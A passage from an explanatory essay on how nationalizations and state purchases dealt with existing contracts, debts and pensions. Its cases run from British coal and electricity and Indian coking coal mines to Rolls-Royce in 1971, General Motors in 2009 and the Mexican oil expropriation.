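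Finally, Aldwick has customarily paid its retired clerks £50 a year, though it never promised to in writing. The Second Schedule excludes pensions, but section 37 required the minister to make regulations giving pensioners the same benefits or "substituted benefits not less advantageous," whether the benefits came from legal rights or "customary practice." A clerk who could never have taken Aldwick to court has better legal protection after the takeover than before it, because the Act included customary benefits.

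The regulations could limit unusual pensions that a company had granted because it expected nationalization. The former owners bore part of the cost of ordinary pensions through lower compensation. The valuers had to assume that a buyer of the colliery would take on its pension burden, which lowered the price the buyer would pay.

Mining also left obligations that could take decades to appear, because old tunnels can collapse and crack the houses above them. If a house cracked in 1950 because of a tunnel that Aldwick had dug in 1935, the owner could claim from the Board as if the Board had dug it. The Board also had to reimburse the old companies for reasonable spending on subsidence claims that remained with them, if the expense fell due after the vesting date. Householders thus did much better than the timber merchant with his unpaid bill, since they could claim from the Board long after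 a company such as Aldwick had distributed its compensation and closed.

### Safety under the Coal Board

Some of a colliery owner's safety assurances were not terms of any contract. If Aldwick had told a local newspaper that it would improve ventilation in its pits, the Second Schedule would not have transferred that promise to the Board.

The Act instead gave the Board a duty of its own. Section 1(4) required it to direct its policy toward securing "the safety, health and welfare" of its employees, making use of their practical knowledge, and covering its costs over good and bad years. It had to pursue these aims in ways consistent with its main duties of mining coal, developing the industry efficiently and supplying customers. This wording was so general that a miner could hardly have relied on it to sue over his pit's ventilation. The existing mining laws probably protected him better,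 and section 49 made clear that the Board had to obey them.

The Board also had to consult the unions about setting up joint bodies to discuss safety. This gave miners a regular way to raise the subject, without guaranteeing any particular result.

Section 3 limited the Board's independence. The minister, after consulting the Board, could give it general directions on matters he thought affected the national interest, and the Board had to follow them. In a fuel shortage, he could presumably have told it to put output first, as long as it stayed within the mining laws. The Board's annual report had to include any direction he gave unless he thought publishing it would harm the national interest.

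A trust whose income paid for research into the causes of mining dangers fared worse. Two senior civil servants had created it by deed in 1926, and the Act ended it. The minister had to sell its investments and pay the proceeds to the Exchequer, the government's central account. In its place, he took on a duty to secure research into miners' health and safety with money from Parliament. The trust's purpose survived, and the new duty may have been wider than the old one, but the research had lost its own capital and now depended on each year's budget.

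Parliament was more careful with the halls and sports grounds that miners' welfare money had paid for. Trustees held these for the miners who used them. The minister could change a trust's terms only if most of those present at a meeting open to all the beneficiaries approved.

### Railways, electricity and gas

The later nationalization laws transferred more obligations than the coal Act had. The long title of the UK Parliament's *Transport Act 1947* refers to the transfer of "property, rights, obligations and liabilities." The new owner, the British Transport Commission, began work on 1 January 1948. It acquired the four main railway companies and London's passenger transport board, along with ships, ports and hotels, according to the Science Museum Group's *British Transport Commission*.

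Replacing one name with another in thousands of old documents caused some odd difficulties. According to Hansard for 30 April 1947, the Solicitor-General gave the example of a contract requiring building work to satisfy a railway company's chief clerk. The company would soon have no chief clerk, so the Bill substituted whoever held the equivalent post at the Commission.

The Bill also ended contracts between a railway company and a road haulier if the Commission took over both, since the Commission would otherwise have a contract with itself. Selwyn Lloyd, who later opposed clause 13 of the steel Bill, asked what would happen if a third party had rights under such a contract. The Solicitor-General replied that the contract would then survive.

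The railways also had statutory obligations. Over the previous century Parliament had authorized individual lines through several thousand private Acts, often with conditions attached. The Financial Secretary to the Treasury said the general object was to give the Commission all the rights and obligations in these Acts. The Bill did remove one protection for lenders, by cancelling debenture stock that the four main companies had created as additional security for certain loans. The Commission would still owe the loans, and the Financial Secretary argued that its credit was at least as good as the security the lenders were losing.

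The Commission could also disclaim some contracts. A disclaimed contract would not pass to it, and any claim to recover money already paid under that contract would stay with the old company, as the Solicitor-General explained in Hansard on the same day. George Strauss, then a junior transport minister, moved amendments to protect ordinary business. Under these, the minister could exempt a contract in writing, or a whole class of contracts, even after the parties had signed. A signal manufacturer worried about a large order could ask for approval and find out whether its contract was exempt.

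The electricity law of 1947 had the most complete set of rules. It transferred every agreement of the electricity companies to a public board, written or not, including those the companies could not have transferred themselves. The only general exception was for agreements that could not work with a board as the new party. Parliament used much the same formula when it reorganized the industry in the *Electricity Act 1957* and when it merged the gas boards in 1972.

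The drafters provided for contracts that depended on the old company's circumstances. If a company had promised its engineer 1% of its profits, the board had to estimate what the profits would have been without the takeover and pay him 1% of that. An employee had to accept reasonably equivalent work for the board. Lawsuits already under way continued with the board in the company's place, so a farmer suing a power company over polluted water would not have had to start again. Rights under the company's shares and bonds did not carry over, and neither did most directors' contracts.

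Parliament probably transferred so much because it dissolved the electricity companies on the vesting date. The coal Act could leave a bank loan with Aldwick because Aldwick still existed, but a loan left with a dissolved company would have had no debtor. The treatment of town councils supports this explanation. Many councils had run their own electricity supply, and they continued to exist. Their electricity loans legally stayed with them, and the power stations passed free of any mortgage securing those loans.

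An electricity board could disclaim an agreement made or changed on or after 19 November 1945, the day Herbert Morrison, a senior minister, announced plans to nationalize transport, electricity and gas. The grounds were almost the same as for coal, but several details favored the other party. The board had only three months to act. It had to pay for goods it had already accepted, and a manager could go to arbitration without asking a minister. A supplier with a claim for money already paid under the disclaimed agreement could pursue the board, since the old company was gone.

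The 1948 gas law followed much the same pattern. On 1 May 1949, area boards took over more than a thousand companies and municipal gasworks, along with their contracts. The boards could disclaim unnecessary or imprudent agreements going back to the same date in 1945. Profit-sharing schemes between gas companies and their workers raised a separate problem.

### Indian banks and coking coal mines

India used two very different methods within a few years. It nationalized fourteen large banks in July 1969. The Supreme Court struck down the first law in February 1970, and Parliament soon passed a replacement that took effect from the original date. The 1970 law moved each bank's business and all its liabilities to a new state-owned bank, including contingent liabilities such as a guarantee that nobody had yet called on. Existing contracts bound the new bank as fully as they had bound the old one,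 and staff kept their terms and pension rights until the new bank lawfully changed them. The old bank companies received compensation.

In 1972 the Indian government took more than 200 mines that produced coking coal, the kind steelmakers need. *The Coking Coal Mines (Nationalisation) Act, 1972* left the former owners responsible for everything owed from before 1 May 1972, including wages, pensions, taxes, and later court judgments about earlier disputes. The mines passed to the state free of all mortgages.

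The government paid a fixed sum for each mine, and creditors could claim against it through an official called the Commissioner of Payments, who distributed the money. Some of the sums were tiny. The Act set the sum for the New Chasnalla mine at 5,000 rupees. If its creditors had proved ordinary claims of 50,000 rupees, each would have received about a tenth of what it was owed, plus a little interest. Creditors also needed the government's consent to have a court wind up the mining company.

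The Act at first ranked the miners' unpaid wages ahead of only other unsecured debts. A 1973 amendment moved unpaid wages and unpaid contributions to pension and welfare funds ahead of all other debts, including secured loans. A lender with a mortgage on a mine could therefore lose its priority to the miners after the state had already taken the mine.

Section 29 covered contracts for future business. Any contract for service, sale or supply that an owner had made before 1 May 1972 would lapse 120 days after the president assented to the Act, unless the government ratified it in writing. The president assented on 17 August, so the government had until 15 December to ratify.

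The government could let a contract go by withholding ratification only if it was satisfied that the contract was unduly onerous, in bad faith, or detrimental to the interests of the mine. It also had to give the parties a hearing and record its reasons. But it could ratify a contract with whatever changes it thought fit, and the three grounds did not apply to changes. A coal buyer could therefore keep its contract but have to pay a higher price. The Parliament of India repealed the Act in 2018, long after those contracts had ended or continued on new terms.

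### Passing unless rejected, or lapsing unless ratified

British coal contracts passed to the Board unless the Board rejected them, while Indian coking coal contracts lapsed unless the government ratified them. If no one acted on it, Northmoor's agreement to sell chlorine to the waterworks at a fixed price would continue under the British rule but lapse under the Indian one.

| Situation | Passes unless rejected (British coal rule) | Lapses unless ratified (Indian coking coal rule) |
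|---|---|---|
| No official ever reads the contract | The public board must deliver the chlorine | The contract ends after 120 days |
| The price was sensible, but the market price has since doubled | The board must deliver at the old price | The government can refuse to ratify, because the contract now harms the plant |
| Northmoor carelessly agreed a low price after the takeover became likely | The board can reject the price within twelve months, and an arbitrator can overrule it | The government can refuse to ratify, after hearing the waterworks |
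| Officials want to keep the waterworks as a customer at a higher price | They generally need its agreement | They can ratify the contract with a new price, after hearing the waterworks |

Delay hurts the state under the British rule, because the state must find bad contracts before the deadline and is bound by any it misses. Under the Indian rule, the waterworks bears the risk of delay, so it has a strong reason to write to the ministry and ask for a decision.

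This is an argument for the Indian rule where records are poor, since the waterworks knows about its own contract and a new public owner may not. The Indian government evidently knew little about some of the mines it was taking. The Act's list gives the name of the owner of one mine, New Suratand, as "Not Available," so officials probably had no file of that owner's contracts either.

But the Indian rule was harder on honest suppliers. A firm due to deliver pumps in January would have to decide in the autumn whether to buy steel for them, without knowing if it still had a customer. The government could also use the deadline to bargain, since a supplier facing the loss of its whole contract might accept a lower price. The required hearing offered some protection, but the officials who held it worked for the new owner. Britain had sent disputes over rejected terms to arbitrators chosen from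 a panel appointed by the Lord Chancellor.

The two rules also set different tests for contracts. British arbitrators asked whether the terms were necessary and whether the company had been imprudent when it agreed to them, while the Indian government could ask whether a contract was detrimental now. Long-term contracts exist largely to protect one side when prices move, so a test of present harm lets the state escape a contract just when the other party most needs it.

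The Indian law required the government to give a hearing and written reasons before leaving a contract unratified, but if officials did nothing, the contract still ended on 15 December. A supplier could presumably have asked a court to order a proper decision, but by then it might have sold its goods elsewhere.

This approach would not have worked for the banks. Deposits are contracts too, and millions of savers would have withdrawn their money in the first week rather than wait 120 days to learn whether the government would ratify theirs. The government could risk a harsher rule with a colliery's suppliers because they had no quick way to leave, as many had already delivered their goods and were waiting for payment.

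## Buying the assets and leaving the debts, Rolls-Royce in 1971

In 1971 the British government bought the factories, stock and designs of Rolls-Royce's aero-engine business from a receiver and left the debts with the insolvent company. No statute forced the sale or transferred contracts. The coal Act had passed working contracts to the National Coal Board automatically, but a Rolls-Royce contract moved only if the new owner and the counterparty both agreed. This suited ministers, because one contract had caused most of the company's financial trouble.

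### The engine contract

In March 1968 Rolls-Royce agreed to supply engines for the TriStar, a large airliner that the American company Lockheed was developing. The engine, the RB211, was a major technical advance that Rolls-Royce was still developing. The contract bound Rolls-Royce to deliver 540 engines at £350,000 each, on set dates and with a set performance. The British government agreed to contribute up to £47 million in "launching aid," about 70% of the expected development cost.

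According to Hansard, Anthony Barber, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the House of Commons on 8 February 1971 that development would cost at least £170 million, compared with the original estimate of £65 million. Each engine would cost about £460,000 to build, so Rolls-Royce would lose £110,000 on every one it delivered, or about £60 million on the whole order. The engines would also be late. Rolls-Royce thought a six-month delay could bring claims of £50 million, and nobody could estimate the claims for a longer delay.

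Ministers had offered another £42 million of launching aid the previous autumn, on condition that independent accountants reported favorably. The accountants were still working when Lord Cole, the new chairman, told the government on 22 January that the company could not meet the RB211 program. According to Hansard, the directors concluded that company law did not let them go on trading even with the full £42 million. On 4 February, at the board's request, the trustees for the debenture holders, who were lenders with security over the company's property, appointed Rupert Nicholson as receiver.

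### Why ministers did not buy the shares

Some opposition MPs wanted the state to buy the company's shares. Barber refused because this "would have involved assuming in full the company's huge liabilities." He overstated the law, because owning the shares would not by itself have made the Treasury liable.

But he was right about the practical effect. The Royal Air Force could not fly many of its aircraft without Rolls-Royce engines and spares, so a government that owned the company could not have let it fail. It would have had to pay Lockheed's claims or finance the loss on 540 engines to keep the military work going.

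Barber also said that the government had "no liability in respect of the contract between Lockheeds and Rolls-Royce," and that continuing the RB211 would require a completely new arrangement. This was sound law, and ministers had taken the same position before the collapse. On 20 January, two weeks earlier, Frederick Corfield, the Minister of Aviation Supply, told the Commons that the government was not a party to the contract, according to Hansard. The MP who had asked him found it extraordinary that £47 million of public money was supporting a contract the government had not signed.

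The UK Parliament passed the *Rolls-Royce (Purchase) Act 1971* in less than two weeks. One of its two sections only gives the Act its name. The other lets ministers spend public money on acquiring "any part" of the company's business and assets, and on running what they acquire. The words "any part" let ministers choose what to buy. The Act does not transfer anything or mention any contract or debt. It did not need to do either, because the receiver was willing to sell and ministers needed only permission to spend.

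The government set up a new company, Rolls-Royce (1971) Limited, and held all its shares. On 17 March the new company, the receiver and the ministry signed an outline agreement for the purchase, but they had not yet decided the price or exactly which assets it would cover. They agreed to negotiate a fair price and, if negotiations failed, to be bound by an expert's decision (Hansard, 1971). The new company took over the aero-engine, marine and industrial turbine businesses at midnight on 22 May, two years before the price was known.

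The patents had passed earlier to the government itself. MPs worried that overseas creditors might seize engine designs, and a minister explained in October that the transfer safeguarded their use (Hansard, 1971). British courts would respect the receiver's control of the company's property, but foreign courts were less certain to do so.

### Jeremy Thorpe's objection

Jeremy Thorpe, the leader of the Liberal Party, supported the purchase of the engine divisions. But he thought the government would sell the profitable parts, keep what defense required, and leave a shell to take the Lockheed contract "to the grave of bankruptcy." He objected in the Commons that this came "perilously close to using a legal device to avoid paying one's debts."

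Thorpe thought it was the first nationalization to involve a possible liability to a foreign company. He worried about Britain's reputation when it next tried to sell an advanced product abroad. He also pointed out that Lockheed was close to failure and that the American government could copy the method, taking the parts of Lockheed that built missiles and leaving its creditors with a shell. He wanted the state to buy 51% of the whole of Rolls-Royce and then renegotiate the contract.

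Barber answered that he was responsible to the taxpayer. Rescuing the company as it stood would have meant helping directors carry on a business they knew to be insolvent, with no reasonable prospect of paying its debts. Cranley Onslow, a junior minister, added in February 1973 that the bankruptcy was unique only in its size, and that any company could fail in the same way.

I find the government's answer persuasive on the law.

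An insolvent company's creditors are entitled to what its property is worth, and a buyer who pays a fair price takes nothing from them. But the state was the only realistic buyer for a business so closely tied to defense, and every pound it saved on the price would come from the creditors. Thorpe's objection therefore depended on the price, which nobody had yet settled.

John Stonehouse, a former Labour aviation minister, argued in 1973 that the bankruptcy had been unnecessary because Lockheed needed the engine and would have agreed to better terms anyway (Hansard, 1973). Onslow replied that the talks had taken months even after the receivership had removed the uncertainty about Rolls-Royce's finances. Lockheed also seems unlikely to have given up its claims for delay while it still had a solvent company to sue.

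### Lockheed's new contract

The receiver disclaimed the RB211 contract as onerous. Lockheed could then have claimed damages, but only as one of thousands of unsecured creditors of an insolvent company, and it would still have had no engines for its aircraft. The new Rolls-Royce needed Lockheed almost as much as Lockheed needed the engines, because the RB211 had no other significant customer.

Corfield announced the outline of a new deal on 10 May 1971. Hansard (1971) reports that Lockheed would cancel the penalties for delay under the old contract and pay about £50 million more for the first 555 engines. That is roughly £90,000 an engine. The £110,000 that some accounts give as the rise was Barber's estimate of the loss on each engine under the old contract.

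The base price for a set of three engines rose from $2,446,340 to $2,995,116. The new contract also let the price rise with the cost of labor and materials, and by February 1972 Corfield expected the 555 engines to average about £500,000 each, according to Hansard (1972). Lockheed could still claim damages for inexcusable delay, but only up to limits set in the contract.

Neither side wanted to commit to a project that the other might be unable to finish. Article 40 of the contract, which Hansard (1971) reproduces, therefore set conditions. The American government had to be ready to guarantee up to $250 million of credit for Lockheed, Lockheed's airline customers had to confirm that they still wanted the TriStar, and the British government had to provide enough money for the engine. The contract would lapse unless these conditions were met by 8 August 1971. Congress approved the guarantee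 in early August, by one vote in the Senate, and the companies concluded the contract in September.

The engine was still expensive for the British state, even without liability. In May 1971 Corfield expected the government to spend about £100 million more on development, plus about £30 million on production losses that the higher price would not cover. The government's White Paper of January 1972 raised the estimate to £170 million. By July 1974 it had fallen to £142 million, according to Hansard (1974), partly through real savings and partly through changes in financing and accounting. By leaving the contract behind, the state had avoided the old penalties and the old price, and had been able to decide whether to continue at all. Corfield maintained that this cost much less than a rescue before the receivership would have.

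### Airlines and air forces

Five airlines, including TWA and Air Canada, had ordered spare RB211 engines directly from the old company. Article 40 required them to let the new company take over these contracts, with changes to the price, delivery dates and specification. They also had to release the old company and its receiver from all claims under the contracts, which meant giving up any right to compensation for earlier problems.

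About 80 air forces and 200 airlines used other Rolls-Royce engines. They had no automatic right to hold the new company to the old company's promises, but they were in little danger of losing their supplies, because maintaining those supplies was the main purpose of the takeover. Stonehouse said that the government had assured overseas customers of the same service as before, and that the Royal Air Force went on buying parts almost as usual.

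Customers with engines in service had far more influence than people to whom Rolls-Royce only owed money. The new company wanted to sell those customers spare parts for decades, so it had a commercial reason to treat them well.

### The subcontractors

A firm still waiting to be paid for turbine blades it had delivered in December 1970 had a claim only against the old company. In March 1972 the government estimated that Rolls-Royce had owed its trade creditors about £57 million. A year later the figure was £75 million across about 7,500 claims, some of which the receiver might not accept. The creditors ranged from forges to window cleaners. Onslow estimated that there were about 1,000 subcontractors.

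Many suppliers had kept supplying Rolls-Royce as its payments fell three, then six, then nine months late. Philip Whitehead, an MP from Derby, where the company had its main factories, said they had understood that more government money was coming whatever the accountants found. Stonehouse spoke of nods and winks from ministers and said the government owed these firms "a debt of honour."

Ministers denied giving any such assurance. Corfield had told the Commons in November 1970 that the £42 million depended on the accountants' check, and launching aid was always a fixed contribution to one engine. But even some of the company's lenders may not have understood this, and a window cleaner in Derby is unlikely to have known more than they did. The White Paper, as quoted in Hansard, acknowledged that the Bank of England had not told the merchant banks involved about the check because it did not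 consider it significant enough.

The treatment of parts already in the factory caused particular anger. Suppose a firm delivered £10,000 worth of castings in January 1971. The old company owned them from delivery, although it had not paid for them. The receiver sold them to the new state-owned company, which built them into an engine that it could sell to the Royal Air Force. The supplier's invoice remained unpaid.

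Stonehouse said that some people would call this embezzlement. Onslow replied that the new company was paying for the castings, but had to pay the receiver, who would divide the money among all the creditors. If it had paid the casting firm directly, the firm would have done better than a caterer with an equally good claim. Sharing the money this way is the normal rule in insolvency. A supplier can protect itself by keeping ownership of its goods until the customer pays, though few British suppliers did so at the time.

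The new company did not have to honor the old supply contracts, but it needed parts. Corfield expected it to keep most suppliers for the engines already in production. Whitehead said suppliers it still needed had received their money, and Onslow thought others might have recovered some of their losses by negotiating higher prices. Suppliers whose parts it no longer wanted could not recover losses that way.

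By February 1973 the creditors had received about 15% of the value of the invoices the receiver had agreed, according to Stonehouse. He believed one supplier, Avica, was owed about £80,000. At that rate, Avica would have received about £12,000 after two years if the receiver had agreed all its invoices. Onslow said only a small number of subcontractors had gone into liquidation.

### Workers and their shares

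The takeover kept most of the workforce employed, but it gave nobody a right to a job. Britain had no rules that moved staff automatically with a business until 1981. Barber warned that substantial redundancies were inevitable. Accountancy Age's *Obituary* of Nicholson says none of the 80,000 employees lost their jobs. That is hard to reconcile with Barber's warning or with the "wholesale shakeout" Whitehead described in 1973.

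An employee injured before the receivership had a claim against the old company. Unless insurance covered it, the claim ranked with other unsecured claims, as Corfield explained in Hansard (1971). Without that cover, a fitter who lost a finger in January 1971 would have ranked alongside the caterers, although his state injury benefits would have continued.

About 10,000 employees also owned shares in Rolls-Royce. Whitehead said they had accepted shares worth up to £500 in place of pay, with a promise that the company would buy them back at a guaranteed value. Families treated the shares as savings. In November 1970 the company told the employees that it could not buy any back for the time being, and most accepted this out of loyalty. Three months later the company went into receivership, and because an insolvent company pays its shareholders last, the employees were behind all its creditors.

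### What the creditors finally received

The unsecured creditors' prospects depended largely on the price of the engine business. Press reports that Whitehead quoted in 1973 put the receiver's figure at £165 million or more and the new company's at about £35 million. Whitehead said that at the lower figure, shareholders would get nothing and creditors very little.

Ministers would not intervene, saying the price was a matter for the receiver, the new company and the independent expert. Whitehead replied that the government *was* the new company. It owned all the shares and had agreed to provide whatever money the purchase required. The creditors could not read the agreement that governed the price until December 1972, when the parties released it at the receiver's request.

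They settled in June 1973 for £87.5 million, which also resolved many other claims between them. The expert called the result reasonable and fair to both sides, according to Hansard (1973). The new company deducted $21 million for advance payments on the RB211, presumably because it had credited customers for deposits they had paid to the old company. If so, the old company's creditors bore the cost of honoring those deposits.

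Nicholson also moved the car business into a separate company, Rolls-Royce Motors, and floated it on the stock exchange in 1973. Accountancy Age puts his total receipts at £350 million and says that shareholders eventually received 64.5p a share.

That payment is the best evidence that the subcontractors were paid. A liquidator pays shareholders only from what remains after the creditors, so the unsecured creditors must have received their debts in full. Thorpe's fear that the old company would be wound up with its debts unpaid did not come true. The new Lockheed deal probably helped a lot, because it removed a huge damages claim that would have reduced the money available to suppliers.

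Full payment did not fully compensate the suppliers, who had waited for years during high inflation. Many had borrowed to cover the gap. A firm whose contract did not provide for interest probably received none for the delay, and the money came too late to save firms that had already failed.

### The state as owner, banker and customer

In 1971 the government was careful to avoid liability for the old company's engines, but it later accepted a limited share of the risk on engines from the new company, Rolls-Royce (1971). Under a contract announced in July 1974, the government would contribute up to £20 million toward warranty claims on the first 555 RB211 engines, or about £36,000 an engine. In return, the company would pay the government 7% of the price of each later RB211.

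It was less clear whether the government stood behind the company's debts in general. When Stonehouse raised this in 1973, Onslow first said that the government would take responsibility for the company if it went into liquidation, which he could scarcely imagine. When Stonehouse demanded a clear answer about its debts, Onslow said that it was not a matter of yes or no. He said that the directors ran the company, and that in a liquidation the position would be the same as when Beagle, an earlier aircraft maker, failed. Suppliers had just lost money by assuming that the government would pay, and they had hoped for a plainer promise.

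A memorandum agreed between the Conservative government and the company set out how the state would behave as owner. Tony Benn, the Labour industry minister, published it in June 1974. The board was to act as far as possible "as though it were the board of a privately-owned company," and ministers would stay out of daily management. The company needed the government's agreement before entering new kinds of business or selling a significant part of its existing business. It also had to consult ministers about senior appointments and "pay regard" to declared government policy.

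The memorandum noted that the government was the company's shareholder, banker and main customer at once. These roles could conflict, because the government wanted cheap engines as a customer but wanted the company to make a profit on them as a shareholder.

Benn announced in the same answer that Labour would make the managers of nationalized industries more responsible to their workers. The government had also required Rolls-Royce to cancel contracts with Chile for maintaining aircraft engines and supplying parts. In the next exchange in Hansard (1974), an MP asked whether it would compensate the company, and Benn answered only "No." The episode shows how little the memorandum protected the company's contracts once ministers had a political reason to interfere, although a private shareholder can also tell a company to drop a customer.

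### General Motors in 2009

The United States used a similar method for General Motors, which filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009. A new company, financed by the US Treasury, bought most of the business on 10 July. The Treasury received about 61% of the new company's shares, the Canadian and Ontario governments about 12%, and a health-care trust for retired union members 17.5%. The old company kept some unwanted property and received 10% of the shares, plus rights to buy more, for its creditors.

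American bankruptcy law gave the buyer of General Motors' assets more protection than the British government had in 1971. The court could order that the assets passed "free and clear" of claims against the old company, and could bar people from pursuing the buyer over those claims. The law was also better for suppliers whose contracts the buyer wanted to take over, because the buyer generally had to make sure they received their overdue payments. A parts maker that General Motors still needed could therefore collect on its old invoices, while a British subcontractor in 1971 had to wait for the receiver.

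The new company assumed the written warranties for cars already sold. President Obama had promised in March that the government would back them, and few people would have bought a car from a company that had just abandoned its earlier customers.

Injury claims were more contentious. After state attorneys general and consumer groups objected to the proposed terms, the buyer agreed to accept claims for accidents after the sale, even in cars the old company had built, but not for earlier accidents. If two owners of identical 2006 cars crashed because of the same defect, one on 1 July and the other on 20 July, only the second could sue the new company. The first had a claim against the old company, which paid its unsecured creditors in shares worth much less than it owed them.

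In February 2014 the new General Motors began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch, which could slip out of position while the car was moving, cut the engine and disable the airbags. It eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars for the defect. Some employees had known about the problem for years before the bankruptcy. Owners sued for the lost value of their cars, and people hurt before the sale sued for their injuries. The company relied on the 2009 order in its defense.

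A bankruptcy judge largely agreed with the company in 2015, but a federal appeals court in New York reversed much of his decision in July 2016. The court accepted that such an order can normally protect a buyer from claims like these. But the old company knew or should have known about the defect, and it could have written to the owners, whose addresses federal law required it to keep. It didn't tell them, so they lost their chance to object to the sale, and enforcing the order against them would have violated their right to due process. The court thought the owners might have won concessions, as the attorneys general had.

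| Claim against the new General Motors | Under the 2009 sale | After the 2016 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Repair under a written warranty | The new company accepted it | No change |
| Injury after the sale in an older car | The new company accepted it | No change |
| Injury before the sale caused by the ignition switch | It stayed with the old company | The order no longer blocked a lawsuit |
| Lost value of a car because of the ignition switch | It stayed with the old company | The order no longer blocked a lawsuit |
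| Harm from the new company's own conduct after the sale | It was outside the sale | The owner could sue |

The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in 2017. Under the lower court's ruling, people with older claims still had to show that state law made the new company responsible for the old company's conduct. But General Motors had already set up a compensation fund in 2014 that covered deaths and injuries from the switch before and after the sale. The fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and paid almost $600 million.

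## Expropriating foreign oil companies, Mexico in 1938 and Iran in 1951

Unlike the old Rolls-Royce and the old General Motors, the companies whose oil fields Mexico and Iran took stayed in business. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which lost its Mexican wells in 1938, had others in Venezuela. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which lost its Iranian operations in 1951, kept its tankers, its British refineries and its shares of the oil in Kuwait and Iraq. A London bank that had lent it money was still owed by the same company, which could still pay. Mexico and Iran therefore had little reason to think about such creditors.

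The companies' most valuable contract was often with the state itself. Anglo-Iranian could produce oil in Iran only under a concession from the Iranian government, which was due to run until 1993. Iran's parliament was therefore deciding what to do with the state's own promise as well as with promises between the company and others, which were mostly what British ministers had dealt with.

### The Mexican labor award

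The Mexican takeover grew out of a wage dispute. In November 1936 the national oil workers' union asked for raises worth $8.3 million, paid holidays, health insurance, severance pay and control over almost all hiring. According to *The Empire Struck Back*, a study of the expropriation and its aftermath, the companies complained that they had ten days to approve a 165-page draft contract. They particularly disliked losing control over hiring and firing.

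A commission appointed by President Lázaro Cárdenas reported in August 1937 that the companies could afford a yearly raise of $7.3 million. On 18 December the federal labor board ruled for the workers. CNDH (2026), Mexico's human rights commission, puts the award at 26 million pesos and describes it as wages for the time on strike. But 26 million pesos was then worth about $7.2 million, so the award was almost certainly the yearly raise that Cárdenas's commission had recommended.

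It is hard to tell whether the companies could have paid. Their own accounts showed earnings of $3.7 million for 1936, or $7.0 million before depreciation. The government accused them of hiding profits by selling oil cheaply to their own affiliates, and put the true figure at $15.4 million. Almost all the difference concerned the British-controlled company Mexican Eagle. The American companies had older, declining fields and less to lose, and wanted to show unions in places like Venezuela that they would not give in.

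The companies challenged the award in Mexico's Supreme Court and lost in early March 1938. On 15 March they told the labor board that they could not comply.

Under Article 123 of the Mexican constitution, if an employer refused to accept an award, the employment contracts ended and the employer owed each worker three months' pay as well as anything else that arose from the dispute. The board declared the contracts broken. In a message to the nation, reprinted in Revista de la Universidad de México's *La expropiación petrolera* (1986), Cárdenas argued that the industry would now stop immediately unless the government occupied the plants. A Mexican authority had therefore ended the oil workers' contracts just before the state took over, so the state had none to inherit.

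### What the decree took

*Decreto de expropiación petrolera en México*, which Cárdenas signed on 18 March 1938, expropriated the machinery, buildings, pipelines, refineries, storage tanks, tank cars, ships and other property of seventeen named companies. The Ministry of National Economy could decide which of this property the oil industry needed. The decree took over assets rather than the companies themselves, and it does not mention the companies' debts or their contracts with suppliers and customers. It mentions the broken labor contracts only as a reason for the expropriation.

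The decree relied on a 1936 expropriation law. Article 10 of that law based compensation on the property's taxable value, adjusted for later improvements or damage, and article 20 gave the state up to ten years to pay. Neither article covered what an owner owed to others. Cárdenas promised to pay in cash within the ten years allowed, using a share of the oil from the expropriated property. The government would set that share later. The companies' compensation therefore depended partly on how well the state ran their former wells.

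This could hurt small local creditors. A machine shop in Tampico, for example, might have repaired pumps for the Huasteca Petroleum Company in February 1938 and still been waiting for 10,000 pesos when the nation took ownership of the pumps. Huasteca would still owe the bill, and its parent, Standard Oil of New Jersey, could easily have paid it but was not liable for its subsidiary's debts. The shop could sue Huasteca and try to collect from whatever assets the ministry had left it in Mexico, or wait for the compensation.

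In 1937 Mexican Eagle reached an agreement with the government to drill on federal land at Poza Rica, the one promising new field, in return for a 35% royalty. The agreement took effect in November, four months before the expropriation decree. The decree did not cancel it, but the company could no longer use it because it no longer had any wells or pipelines there.

Because the decree relied on a list of owners, it could also miss some. In July 1942 Mexico's Supreme Court ordered the government to return two large properties to Standard Oil because the list did not include the companies that owned them, according to the Gisborne Herald's *Return to U.S. Firm* (1942). The list also omitted the owners of at least ten other holdings. The companies on the list asked the ministry to revoke the decree and went to court when it refused, as papers from Mexico's Supreme Court, the SCJN (2021), show,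 but they lost in 1939.

### The workers' severance pay and the award

The constitution required the employer that had refused the award to pay the three months' severance, and the decree did not transfer that debt to the state. A driller who earned 200 pesos a month could therefore claim 600 pesos from his old company, plus any back pay due under the award, but by then the company had lost most of its property in Mexico. It is unclear how many workers collected. Most of them kept working at the same wells for the government, so they had less reason to pursue pay meant to compensate for losing a job.

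The raise was more awkward for the government, which had enforced an award that the companies said they could not afford and now owned the business that would have to pay it. The state company, Petróleos Mexicanos (Pemex), probably had no legal duty to apply the award, which bound the old companies and concerned contracts that had ended. Pemex applied the terms only in part. In 1940 it asked the federal labor board, which had made the award, to approve cuts, arguing that the industry was short of money.

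Pemex had some excuse, because the foreign companies had organized a boycott of Mexican oil, and Pemex had trouble finding buyers, tankers and spare parts. But the workers had supported the takeover partly because they expected better pay, and *The Empire Struck Back* finds that the takeover did not raise their wages.

### The American and British settlements

The American companies at first demanded far more than Mexico would pay. Sinclair settled separately in 1940 for $8.5 million. An agreement in 1942, reported in Time's *Oil Gram of Flesh*, covered the others. An expert from each country, Morris Cooke and Manuel Zevada, had valued these companies' property at $23,995,991, of which $18,391,641 was for Standard Oil of New Jersey. The US State Department's Office of the Historian gives the total payment as roughly $29 million. The difference is interest at 3% a year from the date of the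 takeover.

*The Empire Struck Back* concludes that American sanctions pushed Mexico into paying more than the property was worth, whereas Time magazine thought Mexico had won "hands down." Time compared the payment with what the companies had asked for, while the study compares it with the market value of what they had lost. The study's measure is more useful because Mexican oil production had fallen every year from 1921 to 1933 as salt water got into the fields, and investors had marked down the companies' shares long before Cárdenas acted.

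The British did not settle until 1947. They received $130 million, about $81 million for the property and the rest as interest on payments spread over fifteen years. Mexican Eagle received so much more than the American companies mainly because it had owned the Poza Rica oil field.

Neither total shows a deduction for severance pay, unpaid taxes or local debts. If the negotiators allowed for such claims, they did so before arriving at the total. A lump sum settles the dispute between the state and the owners, but it does not pay local creditors such as the machine shop in Tampico. The company that owed the shop money had funds again, but most of them were in New York.

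### Iran's nine-article law

Iran's parliament took more care over claims and customers. It nationalized the oil industry on 20 March 1951 with a one-sentence law. A second law, in force from 1 May, set out the procedure in nine articles. The Iranian Embassy's *Some Documents on the Nationalization of the Oil Industry in Iran* gives both in English. The law applied to a company in which the British government had held a majority of shares since 1914.

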